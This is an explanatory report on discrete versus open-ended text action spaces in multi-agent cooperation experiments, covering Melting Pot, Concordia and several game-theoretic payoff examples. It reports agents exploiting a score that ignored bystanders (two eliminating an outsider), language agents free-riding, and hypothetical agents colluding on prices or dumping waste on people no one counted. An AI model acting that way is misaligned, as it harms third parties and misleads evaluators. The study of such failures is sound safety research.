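# Open-ended text actions and discrete action spaces in multi-agent safety experiments

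## What is an action space, and why does it matter to experiments on cooperation?

An action space is the set of actions available to an agent at a given point in an experiment. It is discrete if someone can write it out as a finite list, such as eight moves on a grid, or just "cooperate" and "defect". Researchers who study how AI systems treat one another long worked with discrete action spaces. Agents built on large language models can also take open-ended text actions, which means they can write whatever they like. They can haggle over a price, promise to join a strike or propose a deal not covered by the rules, but what they write changes nothing in the simulated world until something else interprets it. A length limit makes the number of possible texts finite, but twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 already give 10⁸⁰ combinations, which is too many to list or to decide in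 advance what each one does.

The distinction matters because researchers need to know what each agent did, and what it was worth to everyone involved, to judge whether the agents cooperated. With a fixed list of actions, they can define the possible actions and payoffs before the first round. If agents act through free text, someone has to interpret what they wrote afterwards to determine what they did and what it was worth.

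### Agents, policies and payoffs

An agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions. It may be a few lines of code, a small neural network trained on one game, or a language model with a program wrapped around it. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or its probabilities over actions, for every history it may observe. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition for language agents. The definition includes history because many of the policies studied in research on cooperation depend on earlier moves. One example is "cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move", a policy in which "cooperate" is one of the possible actions.

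An agent's payoff measures how well it did by its own goal. In a game of many steps, the program gives each agent a reward after each step, and the payoff is usually a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The standard formal model is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. Both functions take the agents' joint action as an input. Free text causes trouble because it can leave it unclear which action an agent took, and then neither function has a definite input.

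Some experiments on cooperation give all the agents one shared reward. Others use mixed-motive games, in which each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests only partly overlap. Du and colleagues use football as an example. Members of a team all want to win, but if each also earns a bonus for every goal they score, the game becomes mixed-motive, because a player may now shoot when a pass would be better. If the opposing manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, the team faces a social dilemma, in which all do better if all cooperate but each has a reason to defect.

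### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma has two players, A and B, each with two possible moves. The whole game fits in a small table of payoffs, taken here from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The first number in each cell goes to A and the second to B.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
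| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A earns more by defecting either way, and B is in the same position, so two players who reason correctly earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Game theorists give the four payoffs letters. R is the reward for mutual cooperation (here 3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), S the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator (0) and T the temptation payoff of a lone defector (4). On the formulation that Leibo and colleagues adopt, a game of this shape is a social dilemma when the following hold:

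- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The third condition rules out games in which two players would do best by taking turns exploiting each other. In the table above, taking turns yields an average of 2 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The fourth condition gives players a reason to defect, which can be greed or fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, while two related games have only one. In Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), a player may defect from greed but not from fear, because being exploited is still better than mutual defection. In Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other player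 will.

### What a list of actions gives the experimenter

When actions come from a fixed list, the experimenter knows every move an agent could have made. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the experimenter can even list policies. A deterministic rule that looks back one round specifies an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such rules, and a computer can quickly play each against all the others. Grid games have far too many policies to list, but the list of actions still limits what an agent can do. The networks that Leibo and colleagues trained had eight output units, one for each permitted action: stepping in four directions, turning left or right, firing a beam, and standing still.

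The program also computes every payoff. In Gathering, one of the two games in the same paper, a player receives a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and no direct reward for hitting the rival with the beam. The score doesn't depend on an observer's judgment, so another laboratory with the same log of moves will calculate the same total.

Finally, a discrete action space makes behaviour easy to count. Over a hundred rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, experimenters can report how often an agent cooperated, or how often it did so straight after its partner had exploited it, which reveals more about its policy. Grid worlds require more care because no single step amounts to "defect", so experimenters count a revealing action, such as firing at a rival. Researchers can still agree on the count when they disagree about what it means.

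### Three designs

Experiments differ in whether and where they let agents use language. In some, the agents choose actions from a list and cannot talk. Melting Pot, a suite of more than 50 grid-world games from DeepMind, works this way. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes each game. In one of them, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players walk about a field of 348 berry plants in three colours. Each player has ten actions: six for moving and turning, three for replanting an unripe berry in one of the colours, and one for firing a beam that freezes another player. Eating a ripe berry gives a reward of 2 if it is the player's favourite colour and 1 if not. Berries ripen faster the more there are of their own colour, and under the game's formula a field of one colour starts out ripening three times as fast as an even mix. Everyone therefore gains if somebody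 replants, but replanting earns no reward and takes time in which others eat. Half the players prefer red and half prefer green, and they cannot discuss which to plant. The closest thing to a message is the colour of a player's figure, which changes to match the last berry that player planted.

Other experiments let agents talk freely but require them to choose their moves from a list. In Reality Show, one of five settings that Smith and colleagues used in a contest for language agents, contestants discuss strategy, commit to a decision in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Chicken or a Stag Hunt, and then talk again before the next decision. In Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in free messages but submit orders that fixed rules resolve. This design gives agents room to persuade, threaten and lie while keeping the payoff computable. The payoff doesn't measure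 what agents say, however, so someone who wants to know whether an agent lied still has to read the messages.

In the remaining design, everything is text and an interpreter decides the outcome. The main example is Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea from tabletop role-playing games, where one participant narrates the world for the rest. An agent states in plain English what it intends to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast". A game master, a program that includes a language model, decides what happens and records it. The game master can also track chosen quantities, such as each agent's money, and stop an agent from spending more than it has.

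The same software can support both open-ended and discrete action spaces. Reality Show runs inside Concordia with a game master, but in its mini-games players choose between two moves. To interpret a result, readers need to know whether the decision the experimenter scored was selected from a list or interpreted from open-ended text.

### Cheap talk and binding commitment

Game theorists call a message between agents cheap talk if it doesn't bind anyone or change the payoffs. Suppose A writes "I will cooperate" before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if B believes this, B earns 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. B also has little reason to believe it, because A benefits from B's cooperation whatever A plans to do, and so would send the same message either way. The message can do more to encourage cooperation in Stag Hunt, where a player who expects the other to cooperate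 earns 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Promises can also matter more in repeated games, because a partner who remembers a broken promise can defect in later rounds.

A binding commitment changes the moves open to a player or the payoffs that follow from them. If both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma hand over a deposit of 2, which each forfeits by defecting, a lone defector ends with 2 instead of 4, and two defectors end with −1 each. Cooperating then gives a player a higher payoff whether the partner cooperates (3 against 2) or defects (0 against −1). Any deposit above 1 would have the same effect. However, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) note in *Melting Pot Contest* that an agent able to make credible commitments to a peaceful agreement might use the same ability for coercion.

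When agents can only choose from a list, they have a commitment device only if the designer included one. When they can talk before choosing, the program that resolves their moves does not act on the messages, so their promises are not binding unless another rule enforces them. In an all-text experiment, an agent may write that it has signed a contract and paid the deposit, and the game master must decide whether the money has moved and whether the contract holds. Enforcement matters because a kept promise is weaker evidence that an agent is cooperative if a contract would have punished it for defecting than if it could have defected without penalty.

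### From the Melting Pot contest to the Concordia contest

Two contests at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference, show the shift from small trained policies to language agents. The 2023 Melting Pot contest drew more than 600 participants. Each team submitted a group of agents (the focal population) for each of four grid-world games. The organisers placed these agents among their own bots (the background population), which the teams had not seen before. The score was the average payoff of the focal agents, scaled so that anything above 1 beat the best published baseline. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation scored above 1.

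The contest also showed that a score based on exact payoffs can reward the wrong behaviour. The organisers wanted agents that reach their own goals in ways that also promote the welfare of others. But Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background bots badly off, because the score counted only the focal agents' payoffs. In one recorded episode, two focal agents eliminated the only outsider and then shared the territory between them. The top-ranked entry used no learning and consisted of hand-written policies, one for each game. Trivedi and colleagues attributed its success largely to the programmers repeatedly watching where a policy did badly and adjusting it, which worked particularly well because the rules of the games were fairly easy to understand. A short list of moves made the games easy to measure, but it probably also made them easier to script.

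Trivedi and colleagues announced that the successor would use language agents and run on Concordia, but they did not give the loopholes of 2023 as the reason for the switch. The organisers' proposal for the 2024 event, *The Concordia Contest* on the NeurIPS site, cites the rapid development of language models and the prospect that people would soon use personal agents, which would make those agents' readiness to cooperate with humans and other machines very important. Smith and colleagues describe the same shift in the wider field. Researchers had studied how cooperation emerges among agents that start from nothing, and they turned to agents that can cooperate in human settings because language models could now communicate with people in words. The case for using language agents in safety research is fairly strong, because the proposal lists promise-keeping, negotiation, reputation and compromise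 among the skills to test, and a player with only six ways of moving, three of planting and one of shooting can hardly make a promise.

The 2024 contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Each team wrote code that feeds memories and instructions to a language model, rather than training a network. All teams used the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that a richer team could not win by buying a better one. The scoring also changed from 2023, when the game engine added up rewards for things like berries. In 2024, Smith and colleagues report, a reward model based on a language model gave each agent a numerical score using the outcomes the game master had generated.

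## How do grid-world games such as Melting Pot define defection?

A grid-world game produces an exact record of moves and payoffs, but researchers have to decide which patterns of moves count as defection. Some have judged a policy by its behaviour. Others have used the conditions of its training, what the experimenters stopped it from doing or, with language models, the instructions in the prompt.

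### Aggression in Gathering

In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player defects by making a single choice. Leibo and colleagues argued in 2017 that real dilemmas differ because people carry out a decision to cooperate over many actions, can react to what the other side has begun to do, and see only part of the situation. They therefore treated cooperativeness as a property of policies rather than individual moves, and as a matter of degree. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, whose payoffs against each other satisfy the social dilemma inequalities.

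Their game Gathering shows how an experimenter might fill the two sets. Two players move around a small map for 1,000 steps per episode, each choosing one of eight actions at every step. Collected apples grow back after a delay, and a player hit twice by the other's beam leaves the game for a while. The experimenters set both durations. Hitting the rival earns nothing directly, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself until the rival returns. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated aggression as defection. They measured a policy's aggressiveness as its number of shots divided by the time both players were in the game.

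This gives every policy a number, which the experimenter still has to turn into a label. Let α(π) stand for the aggressiveness of policy π. The experimenter picks a threshold c and a higher threshold d, and sorts policies as follows:

- α(π) < c: the policy is cooperative.
- α(π) > d: the policy is defecting.
- Anything in between: the policy belongs to neither set.

Leibo and colleagues accepted the gap because cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree. The gap keeps the two sets clearly apart but leaves some policies unlabeled. The rules of the game don't fix either threshold.

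### An invented example

Suppose that three policies, U, V and W, have played Gathering many times. (The numbers are made up.) U fired 8 shots in 800 steps with both players in the game, V fired 36 in 600 and W fired 60 in 400, which gives rates of 1, 6 and 15 shots per 100 steps. If a rate below 2 counts as cooperative and a rate above 10 counts as defecting, U is cooperative, W is defecting and V is unclassified. The table shows the average number of apples the policy on the left collected against the policy at the top, which can be a copy of itself.

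| | against U | against V | against W |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 60 | 55 | 15 |
| V | 43 | 40 | 20 |
| W | 75 | 50 | 30 |

Pairing U and W in each combination gives the four payoffs of a two-by-two game: R = 60 (U against U), S = 15 (U against W), T = 75 (W against U) and P = 30 (W against W). These payoffs satisfy all the inequalities, including both greed (75 > 60) and fear (30 > 15), so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

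Lowering the upper threshold from 10 to 5 adds V to the defecting set, so every payoff that involves a defector becomes an average over V and W. T falls to (43 + 75)/2 = 59, S rises to (55 + 15)/2 = 35, and P becomes (40 + 20 + 50 + 30)/4 = 35. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 59, one less than cooperating, and against a defector both choices yield 35. Greed and fear have disappeared, so the game no longer counts as a social dilemma, although every apple count in the table is unchanged. The experimenter has to decide whether V, which fires fairly often but gains little from it, is a defector.

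### Empirical payoff matrices

Leibo and colleagues call such a table an empirical payoff matrix because they estimate the payoffs from play instead of taking them from the rules. To get policies, they trained small neural networks by trial and error for 40 million steps under many settings. The networks learned to fire more when apples grew back slowly or when a hit kept the rival away for longer.

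To build the matrix, they sorted policies by training environment rather than by how often each policy fired its beam. Policies trained with plentiful apples and short absences served as cooperators, and those trained with scarce apples and long absences served as defectors. This is a reasonable shortcut because the environment strongly affected how often policies fired. However, a policy that rarely fired would still count as a defector if it was trained in the second kind of environment.

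They then repeatedly drew policies at random from the two sets, let them play an episode and entered the rewards in the matching cells, until the averages settled. Most of the settings that produced a social dilemma produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. The greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. The fear arose because two aggressive players tended to take turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never did.

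Wolfpack, the other game in the paper, needs a different measure. Two players are wolves that chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defection here means hunting alone, so Leibo and colleagues measured the average number of wolves present at a capture. Some trained wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner to arrive. If the experimenters had measured how close the wolves stayed to each other, they would probably have missed the wolves that waited. As they varied the radius and the bonus for a joint capture, Wolfpack's empirical matrices took the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Chicken or a Stag Hunt.

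### Schelling diagrams, Cleanup and Harvest

Payoff matrices become unwieldy with more players. Five players who can each be a cooperator or a defector form 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used Schelling diagrams instead, which need only two curves. Take one player, and suppose that x of the others cooperate. One curve, C(x), shows what this player earns on average by cooperating, and the other, D(x), shows what it earns by defecting. With five players, x runs from 0 to 4. The game is a social dilemma if:

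- C(4) > D(0): a player earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.
- C(4) > C(0): a cooperator earns more among cooperators than among defectors.
- D(x) > C(x) when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

Hughes and colleagues drew these diagrams for two five-player games, Cleanup and Harvest, which later researchers have often reused. In Cleanup, players earn 1 for each apple, but the apples depend on an aquifer in another part of the map. Waste builds up in the aquifer and slows apple growth until none appear, and each episode starts just past that point. Somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the aquifer, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby, and a patch that players strip bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. Cooperating means doing extra work in Cleanup and leaving apples alone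 in Harvest, so no single count of moves could measure defection in both games.

To draw the curves, Hughes and colleagues needed policies that definitely cooperate or defect, so they altered the environment to produce them. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some players from gathering apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they made free-riders by removing some players' ability to clean, and they gave the others a small group reward to encourage cooperation. Measured this way, both games met the conditions for a social dilemma. The method works well for testing a game because it is clear which players cooperate and which defect. It is less helpful for judging an ordinary agent, which may clean for a while, stop, and start again when the apples run out.

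The same paper also shows why a measure of defection from one game can mislead in another. Players in Cleanup and Harvest can fine each other with a beam. Hughes and colleagues used a simple model of envy, giving some agents an extra penalty during training whenever other players pulled ahead of them. In Harvest, even one such agent among five increased the group's total reward, because it fined players who took too many apples. Firing a beam often would count as defection by the standard used in Gathering, even though it protected the apples in Harvest.

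### How Melting Pot scores agents

Melting Pot contains versions of both games, but its main score doesn't measure defection. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests whether trained agents can cope with partners they have never met. Each scenario combines a substrate (the map, the objects and the rules) with a background population of bots. As in the 2023 contest, the focal agents play among these bots, and the score is the focal agents' average total reward, or return. Researchers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but never alongside the bots.

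A scenario can mix the two populations in different proportions. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar bots. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adopt the bots' habits. Leibo and colleagues also included a universalization test, which fills every place with copies of one focal policy to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. An agent that harvests while others clean may do well in a mixed group, but it will get no apples in a group of its own copies.

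Agapiou and colleagues, who expanded the suite to over 250 scenarios, describe two that show how much the background population matters. In both, four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve bots in Allelopathic Harvest, where berries ripen faster the more there are of one colour. In one scenario the bots tend to plant red, so a focal player who replants a green berry as red helps everyone. In the other they tend to plant green, so the same action slows the ripening of most berries on the map, and the focal players do better to accept green despite their preference. An observer who saw only the planting action couldn't tell whether it was cooperative.

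Melting Pot's designers choose how the bots are supposed to behave. They reward a network for particular events, such as cleaning a piece of the river, until it performs that behaviour reliably, and then write a short script that switches between behaviours. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only if other players are cleaning. An experimenter can therefore label the background population in advance, but not the focal agents.

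One family of substrates comes closer to a built-in definition of defection. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, players walk around collecting two kinds of item, which stand for "cooperate" and "defect". When one player hits another with a beam, the engine uses the proportions of items each player carries as the probabilities of the two moves and gives each player the expected payoff. Suppose A carries three "cooperate" items and one "defect" item, while B carries one of each. With the payoffs in the first section's table, A receives 0.75 × 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.75, and B, who has defected more, receives 2.75. The engine can measure exactly how far each player defected, but only because the designers labelled the items beforehand.

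In the suite's other games, a high return may or may not come from cooperation. Leibo and colleagues trained some networks on their own reward and others on the group's average reward. The networks trained on the average did worse overall, partly because some had learned only to cooperate, so defecting bots could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only the networks trained on the average learned to do significantly better than random play.

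Comparisons between scores can mislead as well. Melting Pot rescales returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In a game called Coins, all of Agapiou and colleagues' trained agents seemed to do well because an agent that moved at random had done so badly. When the researchers inspected the policies, they found that none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent scored highest because it stayed out of the way of competent bots and the trained agents didn't. Both papers suggest also measuring how well the background players do and how evenly they share the rewards. These measures reveal harm to others that the main score leaves out, but they don't show whether an agent caused it by defecting or by blundering.

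### Language models in grid worlds

Language models can play these games too, if a program describes the map in words and the model picks a move from a list. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest. In OpenCleanup, players have to discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. In OpenHarvest, they have to learn how the reward for an apple depends on its colour and ripeness. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, and the copies couldn't talk to one another. They played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and kept written notes from one trial to the next.

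To check that the games were social dilemmas, Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams using a single model, GPT-6-Luna, which they prompted to be either a cooperator or a defector. They told cooperators that they cared about the whole group and would give up some of their own apples for it, and told defectors that they cared only about their own score. In OpenHarvest, defectors earned more however many of the others cooperated, so there was both greed and fear. OpenCleanup had greed but no fear, because a lone cleaner gets some apples, while five defectors get very few. The labels describe the prompts rather than the behaviour, and the defector's prompt doesn't forbid cleaning, so the curves compare how one model scores under two kinds of instruction.

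The main runs didn't assign these roles. In OpenHarvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept their apples going much longer than the others and earned 13.5 points per agent, against 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. The prompt told all the agents that a patch eaten bare would never grow back during the trial, so ignorance of that danger can't explain the result. But it also told them that only their own points counted. The experiment therefore shows that the models failed to sustain the resource when told to pursue their own score, not that they wouldn't cooperate if asked.

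An agent's behaviour also changed with the models it played alongside. When Guo and colleagues put Claude Opus 5.5 in a group with four other models, it soon stopped leaving apples to regrow. It wrote in one note, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." In OpenCleanup, it kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had among its own copies. Judged only by the mixed groups, the same model would seem a defector in one game and a cooperator in the other. The runs covered only three sampled configurations of each game, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the general pattern.

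For OpenCleanup, Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning. If sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste cleared, the effective number of cleaners is 1/Σsᵢ², which ranges from 1 if a single agent does everything to 5 if all five agents clean equally. This number fell over the trials for nearly every model, which could mean either free-riding or a sensible division of labour, with some agents cleaning and others harvesting. To distinguish the two, they also looked at the total amount of cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept up both their cleaning and their returns, which fits a division of labour. Teams of four other models, including both GPT-6 models, cleaned noticeably less and earned less, which looks more like free-riding. Some of the agents' notes support this reading. For example, one GPT-6-Luna agent wrote that it could rely on others to clean while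 it harvested.

### Poor navigation can look like defection

Agents may also fail to cooperate because they don't know how. The smallest model in OpenSocialJax, Qwen3.5-4B, had trouble with the tools. In the first trial, its teams took 324 steps on average to clear their first piece of waste, while other models' teams took between 21 and 70. Even in later trials, its agents needed about 21 pick-ups to get each working tool, when two are normally enough, and they often lost a working tool by picking up another. It was the only model whose teams came to share the cleaning more widely over time. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the agents learning the tools late rather than to growing cooperation. A researcher who had measured only the first trial might have concluded that the agents were free-riding.

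In 2017, Leibo and colleagues compared networks of two sizes and found that the larger ones defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They explained that defecting is the harder skill in Gathering, because a player has to aim at a moving rival instead of just collecting apples, while cooperating is the harder skill in Wolfpack, because hunting together takes more coordination than hunting alone. A less capable network will therefore seem peaceful in Gathering and selfish in Wolfpack, even when both games have the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma, as they do in many settings.

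ALEM, a benchmark for language models, suggests how large the gap in skill can be. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of three agents in a survival game where they gather materials, craft tools and fight monsters. The agents can send one another messages, but they act by choosing from a list of moves. The 13 models averaged about 6% of the maximum reward. Even three of the researchers, playing as a team for up to two hours, reached only 22% on the hardest setting. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 15%, about the same as networks trained on the game for a billion steps. The tests included no Claude models and predate the GPT-6 models in OpenSocialJax, so newer models may do better.

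ALEM mainly tests coordination, and Tessera and colleagues don't classify agents as cooperators or defectors. Some of its tasks still resemble a Stag Hunt, because an agent can try for a smaller reward alone or a larger one with others. To get the larger reward, agents must stand on different sides of the same target, face it and act in the same step. An agent that ends up with the smaller reward looks like a Stag Hunt player who doesn't trust the others, but it may have tried to join them and arrived a step late. If a teammate is standing between an agent and the target, the agent hits the teammate instead. An experimenter who counted attacks on teammates, much as Leibo and colleagues counted beam shots, would mistake bad positioning for aggression.

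It is unclear how much of the low score comes from poor navigation. Tessera and colleagues don't think that staying alive or giving valid commands is the main obstacle, since many models survived for a long time without achieving much. They point out that acting in the same step adds to the trouble language models already have with spatial reasoning. General skill at the game isn't enough for coordination. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks, more than any other model except Gemini, but only 4.2% of the reward for coordinated ones.

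An experimenter can partly separate inability from unwillingness by testing whether an agent performs the cooperative behaviour when its own reward depends on doing so. For example, a player alone in Cleanup gets no apples unless it cleans. If it still doesn't clean, its failure to clean in a group is weak evidence about whether it is willing to cooperate.

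## Why is it hard to count payoffs when agents can propose anything?

In a grid world, researchers may disagree about whether a player defected, but the program still correctly counts the apples that player collected. When agents act through free text, the payoffs are uncertain too. An interpreter may misread what an agent did or misjudge its value, and a deal between agents can change the payoff of each action. Some actions may also harm people whose payoffs nobody is counting. Even if every payoff is correct, agents may measure them on incompatible scales, so the payoffs can't be summed.

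### What happened, and what was it worth?

A program can't compute rewards until it knows which action each agent took. If an agent writes "I'll help with the river once I've eaten", the experiment needs a way to decide whether the agent cleaned any waste and then how much that was worth to everyone, and either decision can be wrong.

Suppose A defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma while B cooperates, but A describes its move so politely that the interpreter records it as cooperation. The true payoffs are 4 for A and 0 for B, but the recorded payoffs are 3 each. The error hides A's exploitation of B and makes the group's total appear to be 6 instead of 4. Random errors may partly cancel out over many games, but errors caused by a tendency to read friendly wording as cooperation will not.

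Even when the interpreter identifies an action correctly, putting a value on it can be just as hard. If A offers to recommend B to other traders, one interpreter may assign this a value of 0 because nothing has changed hands, and another may assign it 2 because B will probably sell more. Two laboratories could then agree on everything that happened and still report different payoffs.

Some experiments use an interpreter for only one of these decisions. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language agents trade coloured chips to cross a small board. In one version, a judge model reads the agents' whole negotiation at each turn and decides whether their agreement covers the next move. The game engine then transfers the chips and computes the score. Among 1,155 moves that the judge approved, the researchers found three errors,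 all cases where the judge confused a tile with a nearby one. The approvals were very accurate, but the count leaves out any moves that the judge wrongly refused. The judge's task was also narrow, since it never had to put a value on a promise.

### A promise that changes the game

In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose each player writes to the other before they move: "If you cooperate, I'll pay you 2." If something enforces both promises, the payoffs become:

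| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The payments cancel when both players cooperate. If only one player defects, the defector pays 2 and receives nothing, so it ends with 4 − 2 = 2, and the cooperator ends with 0 + 2 = 2. Each player now does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (2 instead of 1). If nothing enforces the promises, they are cheap talk, and the original dilemma remains.

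The same sentence therefore produces two different games, depending on what the interpreter does with it, and an unreliable interpreter can produce either one. Suppose a game master enforces each promise with probability q, and the players care only about their average payoff. A lone cooperator then expects 2q and a lone defector expects 4 − 2q, so cooperating is the better choice only if q is above ½. Enforcing 60% of promises would remove the dilemma, but enforcing 40% would not.

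The agents may not know q either. An agent that defects may be selfish, or it may expect the game master to ignore the promise. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to state the enforcement rule in advance or find out what the agents believed about it.

The table also assumes that the receiver gains exactly what the payer gives up. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is often false, for example when an owner's attachment to an item makes it worth more to them than to anyone else. If each unit paid is worth only half a unit to the receiver, two cooperators end with 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 each, which is no more than a lone defector gets. A lone cooperator gets 1, the same as in mutual defection, so even with perfect enforcement, neither player has a reason to prefer cooperating.

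### Binding offers can make things worse

Enforcement alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies games in which players first make binding offers to pay one another, depending on what everyone does. The players may still reach an inefficient result, even when contracts cost nothing and everyone knows all the payoffs. Offers can even lead to an inefficient result in a game that had an efficient equilibrium without them. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy alone.) Jackson and Wilkie explain that players use offers to steer the others to their own advantage, which may not be best for the group.

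The example above contains a mild version of this problem. If B has promised 2, A can cut its own promise to 1.1. Cooperating is still the best choice for both, but A now ends with 3 + 2 − 1.1 = 3.9 and B with 2.1.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give a more striking example. Two drivers are heading towards each other. If the first swerves and the second goes straight, they get 1 and 2 respectively, the best total available. If the first goes straight and the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. They get 0 each if both swerve and −10 each if they crash. The first driver makes a binding offer to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. The first driver is then better off going straight whatever the second does, so the second does best to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20,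 while the total falls from 3 to 2. An interpreter that treated offers of money as signs of generosity would misclassify this offer, which works as a threat.

Geffner and colleagues show that it helps if any player can cancel all the offers before play starts. Players rarely have that power in practice, so the paper also presents a procedure in which players make small binding offers over many rounds, and any player can end the bargaining after any round. Suppose two players get 0 each without a deal, but a joint action would give one of them 10 and the other -3. The first player can promise the second 1 more in each of six rounds, until the payoffs are 4 and 3. If either departs from the plan, they stop bargaining and return to the outcome where each gets 0, so neither gains by departing. Language agents could bargain this way too, but the experimenter would need to know exactly which offers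 had taken effect when the bargaining stopped.

### Cooperation or collusion?

Suppose A and B are shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. Their profits could follow the same Prisoner's Dilemma: 3 each if both keep prices high, 1 each if both cut them, and, if only one cuts them, 4 for that shop and 0 for the other. The side payments above would then help the shops fix prices. Suppose also that customers gain 8 when both prices are low and 1 when both are high. Scoring only the shops would make the agreement look like perfect cooperation because their total rises from 2 to 6, even though the total including customers falls from 10 to 7.

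Tewolde and colleagues recommend caution with their own results because agents that cooperate with one another may disregard everyone else. This problem also arises without text. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, two agents eliminated an outsider and shared its territory, but researchers could still find the damage because the game engine had computed the outsider's payoff. In free text, two agents could agree to dump their waste upstream of a village that the game master had never mentioned, and researchers would have no payoff to check for the villagers.

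Outsiders can also gain from a deal. *Game Manipulators* (2023) examines external parties that offer players binding payment contracts to make a profit. If a player pays such a party, a score that covers only the players will count the payment as a loss, even though the party gained the same amount. Experimenters can reduce these errors by deciding whose interests count before the agents start, and by having the interpreter track the effects on everyone included. This still won't cover people nobody considered until an agent proposed something that affected them.

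### Adding payoffs on different scales

Even correct payoffs for everyone affected may not have a meaningful total. In decision theory, an agent's utility is a number that represents how much it prefers one outcome to another. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we multiply all of B's utilities by 10, B still makes the same choices, but the total can now favour a different plan:

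| | Utility to A | Utility to B | Total | Total with B's utilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 20 |
| Plan Y | 4 | 3 | 7 | 34 |

Philosophers and economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. We can infer from B's choices that it prefers Y to X, but not whether its gain is larger than A's loss. In most games, experimenters avoid the problem by deciding that an apple or a point counts the same for everyone. This is reasonable if all the agents are prompted to maximise points, but harder to defend if one agent is trying to save its user money and another is trying to save its user time.

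A common remedy is to rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. This assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally to every agent. For example, if the worst outcome for agent A's user is losing a house and the worst for agent B's user is getting the wrong kind of tea, rescaling counts both losses equally.

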